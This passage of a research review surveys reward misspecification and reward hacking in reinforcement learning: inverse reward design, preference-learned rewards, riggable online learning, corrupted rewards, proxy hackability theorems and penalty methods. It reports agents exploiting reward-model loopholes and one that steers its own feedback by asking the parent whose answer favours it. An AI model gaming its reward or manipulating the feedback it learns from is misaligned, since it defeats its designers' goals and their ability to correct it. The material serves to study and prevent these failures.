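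Inverse reward design could also help the vacuum robot that receives a reward of 1 for each unit of dust it collects. In training attempts too short for the robot to gain reward by dumping dust and collecting it again, either rewarding collected dust or penalising dust on the floor leads it to clean once. The robot should therefore treat both rewards as plausible. In longer attempts, the penalty makes dumping score far worse than cleaning once, so a robot that plans for the worst case across the two rewards cleans once and stops.

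In the table, the robot's caution loses it 6 points when the unknown squares are harmless and 26 when they are valuable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the method avoids a pot of gold as readily as lava, and they suggest that robots should ask the designer instead. The loss from caution is likely to grow as robots become more general, because a robot that works in more places meets more things its designer never considered. A household robot that avoided everything new would be safe but not very useful, and if it asked about everything new instead, someone would have to be available to answer.

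The method has other limits. The true reward must be close to a weighted sum of features the robot can perceive. The robot must solve many planning problems to update its beliefs, and it must know where the designer tested the reward. If the designer copied the reward from another project, or never noticed a hack during training, the central assumption is false.

### Rewards learned from comparisons and demonstrations

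Inverse reward design still needs somebody to write a first reward. Christiano and colleagues did without one by training a reward model on people's choices between pairs of clips. If R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards that the model assigns to two clips, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

P(first preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

If the reward totals R₁ and R₂ are 3 and 1, the predicted probability that the person chooses the first clip is 88 per cent. This prediction depends only on the difference between the totals, as with chess ratings. If the person chooses the second clip, training lowers R₁ and raises R₂. Christiano and colleagues assumed that one answer in ten is random, so that a mistaken answer would not change the model too much.

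Simulated robots learned eight standard tasks nearly as well from 700 human comparisons per task as from the true reward. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips, for which nobody had written a reward, from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour.

Comparisons give little information about how much better one option is than another. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, note that a choice between rewards of 10 and 11 produces the same answer as a choice between 10 and 100. Comparisons also can't teach much about situations the agent never reaches, so Ibarz and colleagues had the agent imitate an expert before it began learning from comparisons. In some runs they also added automatic comparisons that always ranked a clip of the expert above a clip of the early agent. They tested the method on nine Atari games with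 the score hidden from the agent, using up to 6,800 comparisons per game, not counting the automatic ones. It outperformed pure imitation in seven.

They then took the reward model from a successful run, stopped updating it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent didn't do significantly better than the original in any game, even though a finished model should have made learning easier. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The agent found loopholes in the model, so its predicted reward rose while its real score collapsed.

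Human error can't explain these loopholes, because a program answered the comparisons using the real game score. The reward model had learned only from clips of earlier agents, and its predictions were wrong in some situations the new agent reached. When comparisons continued during training, someone could mark down an exploit as soon as it became common. Ibarz and colleagues then saw temporary drops in performance, but they saw persistent reward hacking only when the model stayed fixed. Christiano and colleagues had found something similar in the table-tennis game Pong. When they collected comparisons only at the start, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and played endless rallies.

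Human judges introduced other faults. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes earn more reward by missing the ball and getting an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalised deaths, which the game does not, and the agent became passive. Collecting more comparisons would not have corrected these faults or exposed the apparent grasp. It also requires someone to keep watching, which people hope to avoid by making a robot autonomous.

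### Steering the lesson

Continued feedback creates another difficulty if the agent can plan how its actions will affect the feedback. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020), Stuart Armstrong and colleagues studied this with a simulated agent choosing a career. It could collect money, for a reward of 10 if banking was the right career, or a stethoscope, for a reward of 1 if medicine was. Each step reduced its reward by 0.1. The agent learned which career was right by asking a parent. Until it asked, it valued each career at half its full reward.

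In one version, both parents would say "doctor", and the agent had this information. It should have collected the stethoscope for a reward of 0.9. But it still valued the money at 5 as long as it didn't ask, so it collected the money without asking, for a nominal reward of 4.9 and a true reward of −0.1.

In another version, the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". The agent walked to the mother to ask her, although it already knew her answer, and then fetched the money, for a total reward of 9.5. Going straight to the money would have been better under either career's reward, but only the mother's answer could establish banking as the correct career.

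Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's actions can change, on average, which reward it ends up with. Preventing this isn't quite enough. Suppose a coin toss decides which side a chess program plays, and the program is rewarded if that side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the reward so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. Each colour still has a 50 per cent chance of being rewarded, so the average reward function has not changed. But the program will make the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

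The stronger requirement is that the reward depend only on facts the agent can't affect. Armstrong and colleagues suggest defining the reward by what would have happened under some fixed policy. For example, an agent could maximise the reward that someone would have written in an envelope if they had never switched the agent on. The agent could still put its own message in the envelope, but this would not change what the person would have written. In the career example, the repaired agent collected the stethoscope or the money depending on what the mother would have said if it had gone straight to her.

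This repair conflicts with the remedy for fixed reward models. Armstrong and colleagues write that a learning process that people can modify as it runs is almost certainly riggable, so designers who want to rule out steering have to settle a great deal in advance. The Atari agents avoided the problem because they maximised the current model's predictions and didn't plan how to change the model. A more capable planner might be able to plan such changes.

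### When the evidence itself is corrupt

An agent that treats reward as evidence still needs some reason to trust that reward. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum reward. The paper distinguishes each state's true reward from the observed reward, which may differ from it in any way.

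"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" proves that without further assumptions no agent can do well in every possible case. Suppose true rewards lie between 0 and 1. Every world has a mirror image in which each true reward is subtracted from 1, so 0.9 becomes 0.1, but the corruption also changes so that the robot observes the same numbers. Because the robot can't tell the two worlds apart, it must behave the same way in both. If it earns 90 true points in 100 steps in one, it earns 10 in the other. For example, if the sensor gives high readings for both the shower and baking cakes, the robot can't tell whether the shower is bad and baking cakes is good, or the reverse.

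The result is unsurprising when any corruption is possible, but Everitt and colleagues also prove one that is harder to dismiss. They assume that only a few states are corrupt, that most states offer a decent reward and that the robot can move about freely. Even then, an agent that uses observed reward purely as evidence and tries to maximise true reward does as badly, in the worst case, as an ordinary reward maximiser. With 100 risky states, either agent can lose 0.99 of a possible 1 point per step. The agent can't tell which states are corrupt, so it settles in the one that looks best, which may be a corrupt state such as the shower.

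Cross-checking can solve this. If the robot can learn about the shower from five states, and at most two of them give corrupt information, a majority vote gives the right answer. For example, the robot might ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't allow cross-checking, because the robot observes a state's reward only while it is in that state. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning helps somewhat, but a robot that misperceives human actions in one place may still draw the wrong conclusion about that place.

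Where cross-checking is impossible, Everitt and colleagues suggest quantilisation, which means choosing at random among all the states whose observed reward exceeds a threshold δ. They tested it in a small grid with one corrupt square, which had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, and one or more good squares worth 0.9. These are averages from 100 runs of a million steps:

| Good squares | Method | Observed reward | True reward |
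|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Q-learning | 0.923 | 0.009 |
| 1 | Quantilisation, δ = 0.2 | 0.838 | 0.378 |
| 1 | Quantilisation, δ = 0.8 | 0.979 | 0.049 |
| 4 | Q-learning | 0.924 | 0.009 |
| 4 | Quantilisation, δ = 0.2 | 0.918 | 0.738 |
| 4 | Quantilisation, δ = 0.8 | 0.915 | 0.765 |

Adding more good squares did not help Q-learning but roughly doubled the best result from quantilisation. Individual runs varied widely because a random choice sometimes lands on the corrupt square. Quantilisation therefore depends on good options far outnumbering corrupt ones. Everitt and colleagues say the general version of their algorithm is impractical because it has to evaluate every possible policy.

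### Allowing for human error

A robot that infers a person's goal from their behaviour also needs a model of how people pursue goals, including the mistakes they make. Suppose a person walks to a biscuit two steps away instead of a cake six steps away because they plan only four steps ahead. A robot that assumes the person considered both will conclude that they like biscuits nearly as much as cake, or more.

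*Human irrationality* (2021) compared robots that knew how a person was irrational with robots that always assumed the person was rational apart from random slips. The wrong assumption harmed goal inference far more than the irrationality itself, which sometimes made goals easier to infer. In robotics, a person may steer an arm badly because the controls are unfamiliar, and the robot may then infer the wrong goal.

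No model of people will be perfect, so it matters how much small errors in the model distort the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that a tiny error in the model can cause a huge error in the reward. But the proof uses a contrived case that changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions the robot recorded. For better-behaved models, they proved that the average error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model. In experiments with grid worlds and a simulated lunar lander, some using real human demonstrations, small errors in the model did not produce large errors in the reward.

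*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives another reason for some optimism. If the true reward is probably simple, and the learning method prefers simple rewards, the inferred reward may be close to the true one even when the model of the person is somewhat wrong. The true reward is more likely to be simple for a robot that stacks bricks than for one that has to avoid every vase, socket and wall in a house.

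### Work since 2024

Much recent robotics work on learned rewards uses vision-language models to judge video of the robot, instead of having people compare clips. Broader reinforcement learning research has also returned to the idea that an agent should treat its reward as possibly wrong.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) proposes a method that resembles the cautious planning of inverse reward design. The designer only has to assume how strongly the true reward correlates with the proxy, rather than model how people choose rewards. The method then trains the policy against the worst reward with that correlation. An exact formula gives this reward for any policy, so the method doesn't have to search for it, and designers can inspect the reward to see where the policy is vulnerable. Across a wide range of correlations, the method achieved a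 higher average reward than ORPO, an earlier method, with less variation.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) aims to weaken learning wherever the proxy reward is likely to be wrong. It measures misalignment as the average gap between proxy and true reward over the situations the policy visits. A gap of 10 in a situation that occurs on one step in a thousand adds 0.01 to this average, but it adds 5 if the policy learns to spend half its steps there. The method therefore needs to identify doubtful rewards before the policy comes to rely on them.

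## 2020 to 2025: what an imperfect reward costs in theory

Inverse reward design and related methods try to limit the damage from a wrong reward. Around 2020, theorists began to calculate that damage, asking how far a proxy can differ from the intended goal before maximising the proxy makes things worse. They assume a "true reward" that the agent never sees and that scores every behaviour exactly as the designers would. They need this function to measure the loss, although nobody has one for a real household.

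### Leaving something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied rewards that omit part of what people value. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. A shared limit, such as time or money, prevents all the attributes from increasing at once. The robot's proxy reward includes only some of them, and the robot keeps raising that reward as far as it can.

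Suppose a person values both speed and care in a household robot, and the true value of its work is √speed + √care, so each extra unit of either adds less than the one before. Speed and care together can't exceed 10, and the proxy rewards only speed.

| Speed (the proxy) | Care | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2.83 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

Until speed reaches 8, the robot uses spare capacity and the result improves. After that, it can gain speed only by giving up care, and each unit it gives up was worth more as care than as speed. Splitting capacity into 5 for speed and 5 for care would have been worth 4.47.

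The final result is still better than the starting point, but only because care can't fall below zero in this example. A hurried robot can also break things. If care can go negative and each unit below zero subtracts a point, then a speed of 11 with a care of −1 is worth 2.32, less than at the start, and a speed of 20 with a care of −10 is worth −5.53. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved a general version of this result. Under their conditions, maximising any fixed proxy that omits an attribute eventually pushes the true value below any given level, if the omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds whichever attributes the designers include and whichever algorithm the robot uses.

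The main condition is that, for any level of true value, the states that are both possible and at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, any change to the world must become impossible or undesirable if taken far enough. Diminishing returns usually satisfy this condition. If the true value were speed plus care, the robot could trade one for the other indefinitely while the total stayed at 10, so the theorem would not apply.

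Two changes to the model prevent the loss. The first requires the robot to leave everything the proxy omits unchanged. Care stays at 2, speed stops at 8, and the value stays at 4.24. But the robot then has to protect things that nobody listed, which is the old problem of side effects. The second change lets the person revise the proxy as the work proceeds. At a speed of 8 and a care of 2, an extra unit of care is worth about twice as much as one of speed, so the person starts rewarding care and the robot moves back towards an even split.

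Revising the proxy works only if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how often the person steps in. Without the assumption about waste, the robot might sacrifice a lot of care for a little speed, and the safest plan is to switch it off immediately. In this model, autonomy alone can make a useful reward harmful. A reward for speed works well for a while when someone supervises the robot, but ruins the robot's work when nobody checks it.

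### Proxies that can never do harm

One could ask for a proxy so good that raising its score never lowers the true return. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, by Joar Skalse and colleagues, investigated when such proxies exist. Two rewards are hackable, in their definition, if the available policies include some π and π′ for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards.

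Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each with a true value of 1. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom, and nothing for the kitchen, is safe if the robot makes a definite choice about every room. This is because the kitchen alone is never worth more than a room that the proxy counts. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both other rooms.

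The safe proxy stops being safe once the robot can choose between actions at random. Suppose the robot always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times out of ten. On average, its proxy return is 0.9 and its true return is 1.9. If it switches to cleaning only the attic, every time, the proxy return rises to 1 but the true return falls to 1.

Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all policies, including those that choose actions at random, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy in the same order or if one of them is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same return. The theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions and a Markov reward, which depends only on the current step.

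The proof relies on the fact that return is linear in how often the agent does each thing:

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a),

where F(s, a) is the expected number of times that policy π takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. Each policy is therefore a point in a space with one coordinate for each combination of state and action, and each reward is a direction in that space. Policies with equal return lie on a flat surface at right angles to the reward. If two rewards point in different directions, their flat surfaces cross, and between the surfaces lies a wedge in which one return goes up while the other goes down. When the available policies fill the space around the crossing, some of them must fall in the wedge.

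A proxy can be hackable even when it differs so little from the true reward that the difference hardly matters. Suppose a minute of mopping the floor and a minute of wiping the table each have a true reward of 1, and the proxy gives 1 for the floor and 0.99 for the table. A robot that switches from 100 minutes on the table to 99.5 minutes on the floor raises its proxy return from 99 to 99.5 and lowers its true return from 100 to 99.5, a loss few owners would object to.

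### Fewer policies, safer rewards

Restricting the set of policies can restore safety, but some natural restrictions fail. It doesn't help to allow either only policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy or only policies that rarely act at random. Each of these sets still fills a small region of the space, so it contains part of a wedge.

Skalse and colleagues proved that every finite list of policies with some variety has a safe proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. Their proof starts with the true reward and turns it gradually towards its opposite until two policies first tie. At that point the reward no longer distinguishes the two, but it has not reversed the order of any pair. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* later corrected the variety condition to require that the policies' visit counts not all lie on a single line. Because the proof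 starts from the true reward, it doesn't help a designer who has to write a safe proxy without knowing that reward.

If a proxy is safe for one set of policies, it is safe for every smaller set within it, but not necessarily for a larger one. The puck-collecting robots of the 1990s chose among five behaviours in 16 situations, defined by four yes-or-no conditions, which allows about 153 billion deterministic policies. With 20 conditions, the number of policies would have more than 700,000 digits. As an agent becomes more general, a safe reward can therefore become hackable, but not the reverse. This is about as close as the theorem comes to Dewey's principle, and it doesn't show that the losses grow.

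Skalse and colleagues also conclude that rewarding a robot for a narrow task, such as washing dishes, can't be relied on to keep it from violating its owner's other values. If those values make up the true reward, the dishwashing reward is a proxy for them, and by the theorem, the pair is hackable.

They concede that their definition is "arguably too strict", because it counts any pair of policies that the two rewards rank differently, including pairs that training would never reach. A dishwashing robot is very unlikely to find a policy that leaves the dishes dirty and solves climate change, yet the existence of such a policy would make its reward hackable. A hackable reward also does not guarantee that hacking will occur.

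They suggested ignoring disagreements below some tolerance. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* applies that idea to world models and derives how far ahead an agent can plan before its model's errors could exceed the tolerance. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the strict definition to only two policies, the one that training produces and a reference policy. Comparing these two is enough for a designer who cares only about whether training has made things worse.

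### Where the true reward turns

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) used the same geometry to explain why the true return often rises before it falls. For a finite set of states and actions, the possible visit counts form a solid with flat faces, and its corners correspond to policies that never act at random. Training on a proxy moves the policy through this solid towards the corner with the highest proxy return.

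A hypothetical robot has ten minutes to divide among fast work, careful work and standing idle. The proxy reward is 2 per minute of fast work and 1 per minute of careful work. The true reward reverses these values.

| Minutes (fast, careful, idle) | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 8, 2, 0 | 18 | 12 |
| 10, 0, 0 | 20 | 10 |

Replacing idle minutes with fast ones raises the proxy return most steeply, and it also raises the true return. When no idle minutes are left, the policy has reached a face of the solid and can only move along it. It then replaces careful minutes with fast ones, so the proxy return keeps rising while the true return falls.

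How likely this is depends on the angle between the two rewards. Measuring it requires first removing the part of each reward that every policy earns equally, since that part can't affect the choice between policies. Both rewards average 1 across their three values, and subtracting that average leaves (1, 0, −1) for the proxy and (0, 1, −1) for the true reward, which are 60 degrees apart. Whenever the angle is below 90 degrees and training starts away from the faces, following the steepest increase in proxy return also raises the true return at first, so early progress is weak evidence that a proxy is sound.

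Each time the policy reaches another face, its path bends further from the direction of the proxy, so the same amount of change in behaviour brings a smaller gain in proxy return. Karwowski and colleagues turned this into a rule for stopping. If the designers know that the angle is at most θ, they should keep the first policy πᵢ for which the next step satisfies

(J₁(πᵢ₊₁) − J₁(πᵢ)) / ‖ηᵢ₊₁ − ηᵢ‖ < sin θ · ‖R₁‖.

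Here J₁ is the proxy return, ηᵢ lists the visit counts of πᵢ, and ‖R₁‖ is the length of the proxy after the subtraction. In the example, the first stage of training raises the proxy return by 1.41 per unit of distance, and the second raises it by 0.71. With θ at 60 degrees, the threshold is 1.22, so training stops after the first stage, at eight fast minutes and two careful ones. If the designers knew the angle was at most 30 degrees, training could continue under the rule, because no true reward within 30 degrees of the proxy would fall during the second stage.

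The rule guards against every reward within the angle, but the true reward is usually not the worst of them. If the proxy in the example had been exactly right, stopping early would have lost 2 of 20 points. In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, the rule prevented every drop in true return but lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. They recommend it mainly where avoiding a drop is essential.

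Its guarantee also depends on the angle θ. If the real angle is larger than the designers believe, early stopping may protect them no better than ordinary training. They could estimate θ by having experts judge a sample of behaviour, provided the judgements are sound. Early stopping also requires computing visit counts, which is easy in a small grid but takes a lot of computation and is imprecise for a robot with cameras.

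A proxy reward can be at a small angle to the true reward and still lead to a large loss. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses proxies that give a little reward for reaching an intermediate stage towards the designer's goal. Suppose a robot earns 1,000 for each parcel it delivers and each round trip takes 1,000 steps, so it averages 1 per step. If the proxy adds 50 for each step spent at the loading bay, the robot earns 50 per step by staying there and never delivers anything. The delivery reward is still twenty times the bonus, and the two reward functions point in nearly the same direction. Staying at the bay earns more because the robot can collect the bonus on every step but can deliver a parcel only once every 1,000 steps.

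### Proxies that work for familiar behaviour

If nearly every proxy is hackable, calling a proxy hackable doesn't help anyone choose one. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts instead from how designers pick a proxy. Designers imagine ordinary behaviour and look for a measure that correlates with the goal under that behaviour.

In their definition, a proxy must correlate with the true reward over the states and actions that occur under a "base policy", such as normal human driving. Hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. The correlation requirement excludes absurd proxies, such as the true reward with its sign reversed, and the base policy's true reward is the threshold for failure.

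Laidlaw and colleagues ran one of their tests in a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true reward is lower when journeys take longer, and the proxy is average speed. Under normal driving, higher speeds go with shorter journey times. But when trained on average speed, the self-driving cars blocked the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely while the cars waiting on the ramps never got anywhere. Human drivers almost never stop on a ramp indefinitely, so the correlation between speed and journey time had not been tested in that situation.

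The remedy is to penalise the policy for departing from the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that

true gain ≥ (1/r) · (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)).

Both gains are measured relative to the base policy, in standard deviations, and r is the correlation. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how much the new and base policies differ in the share of time they spend in each combination of state and action. It is 1 less than the sum, over all combinations, of the new policy's squared share divided by the base policy's share.

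With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and a χ² of 1.25, the true gain is at least 0.41. If the policy needs a χ² of 4 to get the same proxy gain, the bound falls to −0.25 and no longer guarantees an improvement. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* says that this method protects only weakly against the worst possible true reward, and derives a tighter bound that raises the guaranteed gain in the first case from 0.41 to 0.50.

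Language-model training commonly uses a KL penalty, which penalises changes in the choice of action. Laidlaw and colleagues give two reasons to prefer their chi-squared penalty. First, small changes in action can add up to very different situations. In a simulator of diabetes treatment, with a proxy that stressed the cost of insulin, a policy that gave only slightly less insulin at each step let glucose levels drift far outside the healthy range. Second, chi-squared divergence rises much more sharply than KL divergence when a policy adopts behaviour that is very rare under the base policy. Suppose a policy spends half its time blocking a ramp. If the base policy did so 1 per cent of the time, χ² is about 24 and the KL divergence about 1.6. At 0.01 per cent, they are about 2,500 and 3.9.

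These are the median true returns from five training runs, where higher is better:

| Task | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy, KL penalty on actions | Proxy, χ² penalty on states and actions | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
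| Watering tomatoes in a grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, training on the proxy was far worse than not training at all. With the χ² penalty, the glucose policy achieved about 86 per cent of the possible improvement over the base policy, but the pandemic policy achieved only 11 per cent. The figures somewhat overstate how well every method would work in practice, because each penalty strength was the best of several, chosen using the true reward, which a real designer wouldn't have.

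Both bounds hold only if the policy never does anything the base policy never does. If it does something new, the proxy's correlation with the true reward on familiar behaviour doesn't limit how bad the true reward could be. A robot can improve on its base policy by doing good things more often, but the bounds don't cover an entirely new method. For them to apply to a general robot, its base policy would need some experience of every kind of work the robot does.

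A KL penalty can fail badly when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. Suppose a glitch gives a score of one billion, and the base policy triggers it once in a million attempts. A new policy triggers it once in a thousand attempts and otherwise behaves as before. Its average score from the glitch rises from 1,000 to one million, although the KL divergence is only about 0.006 and the robot's work is no better. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that with heavy-tailed errors, a policy can get an arbitrarily high penalised reward while its true value stays close to the base policy's. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, the same penalty works, and the true value can become arbitrarily large.

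### An accurate reward model and a bad policy

Designers who learn a reward from data usually test it on examples held out from training. A low error on those examples doesn't ensure that a policy trained on the learned reward will have low regret, which is the difference between the best possible true return and the true return the policy achieves.

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this on three simulated robot-arm tasks. They trained each reward model on 52,326 comparisons between pairs of attempts. A program used the true reward to pick the better attempt in each pair, so the comparisons contained no human error.

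| Task | Test accuracy of the reward model | Success when trained on it | Success when trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In every task, the reward model gave a higher total reward to the poor policy than to the good one, so a better training algorithm would not have helped.

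In the feeding task, nearly all the example attempts brought the spoon to the mouth from the front. The distance between spoon and mouth along that line was positive in front of the mouth and negative behind it. The reward model learned that a lower number was better, when it should have learned that a number closer to zero was better. The two rules agree in front of the face but not behind the head, so the robot earned its highest reward by moving the spoon behind the head. In the reaching task, the arm learned to fold up and spin.

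Removing inputs unrelated to the true reward, such as joint speeds, greatly improved the reaching policy. But Tien and colleagues found that the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons poorly predicted how good the resulting policy would be, and sometimes a change that raised accuracy made the policy worse. Ibarz and colleagues had seen something similar when they trained new Atari agents on frozen reward models. Test accuracy is an average over the behaviour in the data, whereas training searches for the behaviour that the reward model scores highest, which may lie outside that data.

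More preference data doesn't help if it compares the wrong actions. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) gives an example with four actions, A, B, C and D, whose true rewards are −0.9, −1, 0 and 0.1. People compare A with B any number of times, but B with C only once. Because their answers are partly random, there is a 27 per cent chance that the single comparison wrongly favours B. The reward model may then assign a high value to whatever A and B share, and the resulting policy chooses one of them over D, with a regret of at least 1.

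A pessimistic learner does better on the same data. It ranks each option by the lowest reward that is plausible given the data, so it gives little weight to the apparent advantage of A and B, which rests on one answer. D differs from C in exactly the way that A differs from B, and the many comparisons show that this difference is an improvement. As the data grow, the learner's regret shrinks towards zero.

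The same problem arises when an agent has many options and few trials of each. Suppose a robot has one reliable method that works 80 per cent of the time and 50 poor ones that work 30 per cent of the time, and it has tried each poor method twice. There is a 99 per cent chance that at least one poor method has a perfect record, so a robot that goes by average results will almost certainly pick a bad method. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that without pessimism, the data must cover every policy well, because one lucky overestimate can mislead the agent. A pessimistic agent needs data that cover only one good policy, and it will do about as well as that policy. This requirement is much easier for a general robot to meet, but the robot is then limited to what somebody has already tried.

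Accuracy doesn't ensure fast learning either. A reward model that scores a good attempt 0.501 and a bad one 0.499 ranks them correctly, but the difference is too small for the policy to learn much from it. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves, for simple policies, that a perfectly accurate reward model can produce much slower progress on the true reward than a substantially less accurate one. Designers who choose a reward model by its test accuracy may therefore get one that is unsafe to maximise and slow to learn from.

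### Tasks that no reward expresses

All of these results assume that a true reward exists. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked whether a Markov reward can always express what a designer wants. They considered three ways to state a task: as a set of acceptable policies, as a ranking of policies, or as a ranking of possible histories, such as "safely reach the goal in under thirty steps, or at least the halfway point in under twenty". For each, they found tasks that no Markov reward can express.

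One such task is to keep moving in the same direction across a grid. A robot that always goes left is acceptable, and so is one that always goes up. Any reward that makes both policies optimal must make left and up equally good in every square the robot might reach, so a robot that zigzags between left and up will earn just as much. The task needs memory because whether a step to the left is correct depends on the steps before it. If the designer lets the state record the robot's first direction, the reward can simply be 1 for each step in that direction.

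Abel and colleagues' theorem assumes that the designer can't add memory to the state, that the environment is finite, and that the agent doesn't act at random, so it doesn't show that rewards can never express such goals. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) re-examines their counterexamples. One of them requires a reward to distinguish two policies that differ only in a state neither ever visits, so a robot would behave the same way under either.

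They also found that, given a complete description of the environment and the task, an algorithm can efficiently construct a suitable reward or report that none exists. When they tried it on random tasks in small environments, it failed to find a reward for at least some tasks under nearly all settings. Failures were more common when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. Random tasks may be stranger than the ones people care about, so the failure rate is weak evidence about tasks such as household chores.

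Another theorem by Abel and colleagues is more relevant to general agents. It shows that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even when no single reward works in all of them. They conclude that the designer has to know which environment the agent will inhabit. A robot that works in a thousand homes has no single environment to design for, though nobody has shown how often this problem arises in ordinary tasks.

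*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) notes that these theorems rest on counterexamples, and works out exactly when a Markov reward can express three kinds of task that matter in practice: tasks with several objectives, tasks in which risk matters as well as the average result, and "modal" tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does. For example, a robot has a modal task if it should tidy a room while always remaining able to put everything back.

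### Typical rewards

Much of this theory concerns worst cases. Proving that some pair of policies lies in the wedge doesn't show whether training will ever move from one to the other, and a designer may reasonably ask what happens with an ordinary proxy.

The objection only partly applies to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, which covers every proxy that omits something, not just the unlucky ones. But the theorem unrealistically assumes that the robot never stops optimising. In the speed and care example, a robot that stopped at a speed of 8 or 9 did better than one that went on to 10.

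Karwowski and colleagues came closest to measuring a typical case. They generated many small environments, drew a true reward at random in each, and made proxies by blending it with a second random reward. In 19.3 per cent of 30,400 data points, the true return rose and then fell as agents optimised the proxy harder. In the run they illustrate, the true return typically either followed that pattern or kept rising. The drops were smaller for short-sighted agents.

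The 19.3 per cent figure depends on how the researchers mixed the rewards, so it is not an estimate for real robots. Designers watch the robot and correct what they see. These corrections should make their proxies better than random ones on familiar behaviour, but they don't help with behaviour the designers haven't seen.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) write the proxy as the goal plus an error and study what happens as one selects for ever higher proxy scores. They proved that the tail of the error's distribution, meaning how likely extreme errors are, determines whether optimising too hard is merely useless or harmful. If the error never exceeds 1 in either direction, for instance, the policy with the highest proxy score is at most 2 points worse than the best policy on the goal. If the goal ranges from 0 to 10 and one policy in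 a thousand has an error of 100, every top proxy score belongs to a policy with that error.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) adds a third, benign case, in which the proxy stops being informative about the goal at high scores but the goal still reaches its maximum. If every vacuum robot that scores above 95 leaves a spotless floor, the difference between 96 and 99 may be noise, and choosing the higher score does no harm. Someone who looked only at the correlation between score and cleanliness among the best robots would wrongly conclude that the proxy had failed.

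A designer would therefore like to know the tail of the error distribution, which is the hardest part to observe. Someone who watches 1,000 attempts has about a 1 per cent chance of seeing a flaw that inflates the reward once in 100,000, but an agent that practises for millions of attempts in a simulator will encounter it many times.

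## 2022: experiments on whether more capable agents exploit a flawed reward more

A proxy reward can fail when an agent optimises it hard. Two studies in 2022 tested whether a more capable agent does worse than a less capable one with the same flawed reward, one using agents trained in simulators and the other using language models. Their results seem to conflict on what happens when the policy gets larger.

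### Nine flawed rewards

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt wrote a true reward for each of four environments, trained agents on flawed versions of it, and scored the agents on both the true and flawed rewards.

| Environment | What the agent controls | True reward | One of the flawed versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Self-driving cars among simulated human drivers | Short journeys, gentle acceleration | Average speed replaces journey time |
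| Pandemic | Strictness of social distancing rules | Low health, economic and political costs | Leaves out political cost |
| Diabetes treatment | Insulin doses | Low cost of treatment | Health risk replaces cost |
| Riverraid, an Atari game | A plane flying along a river | A good score with smooth movement | Penalises jerky movement too little |

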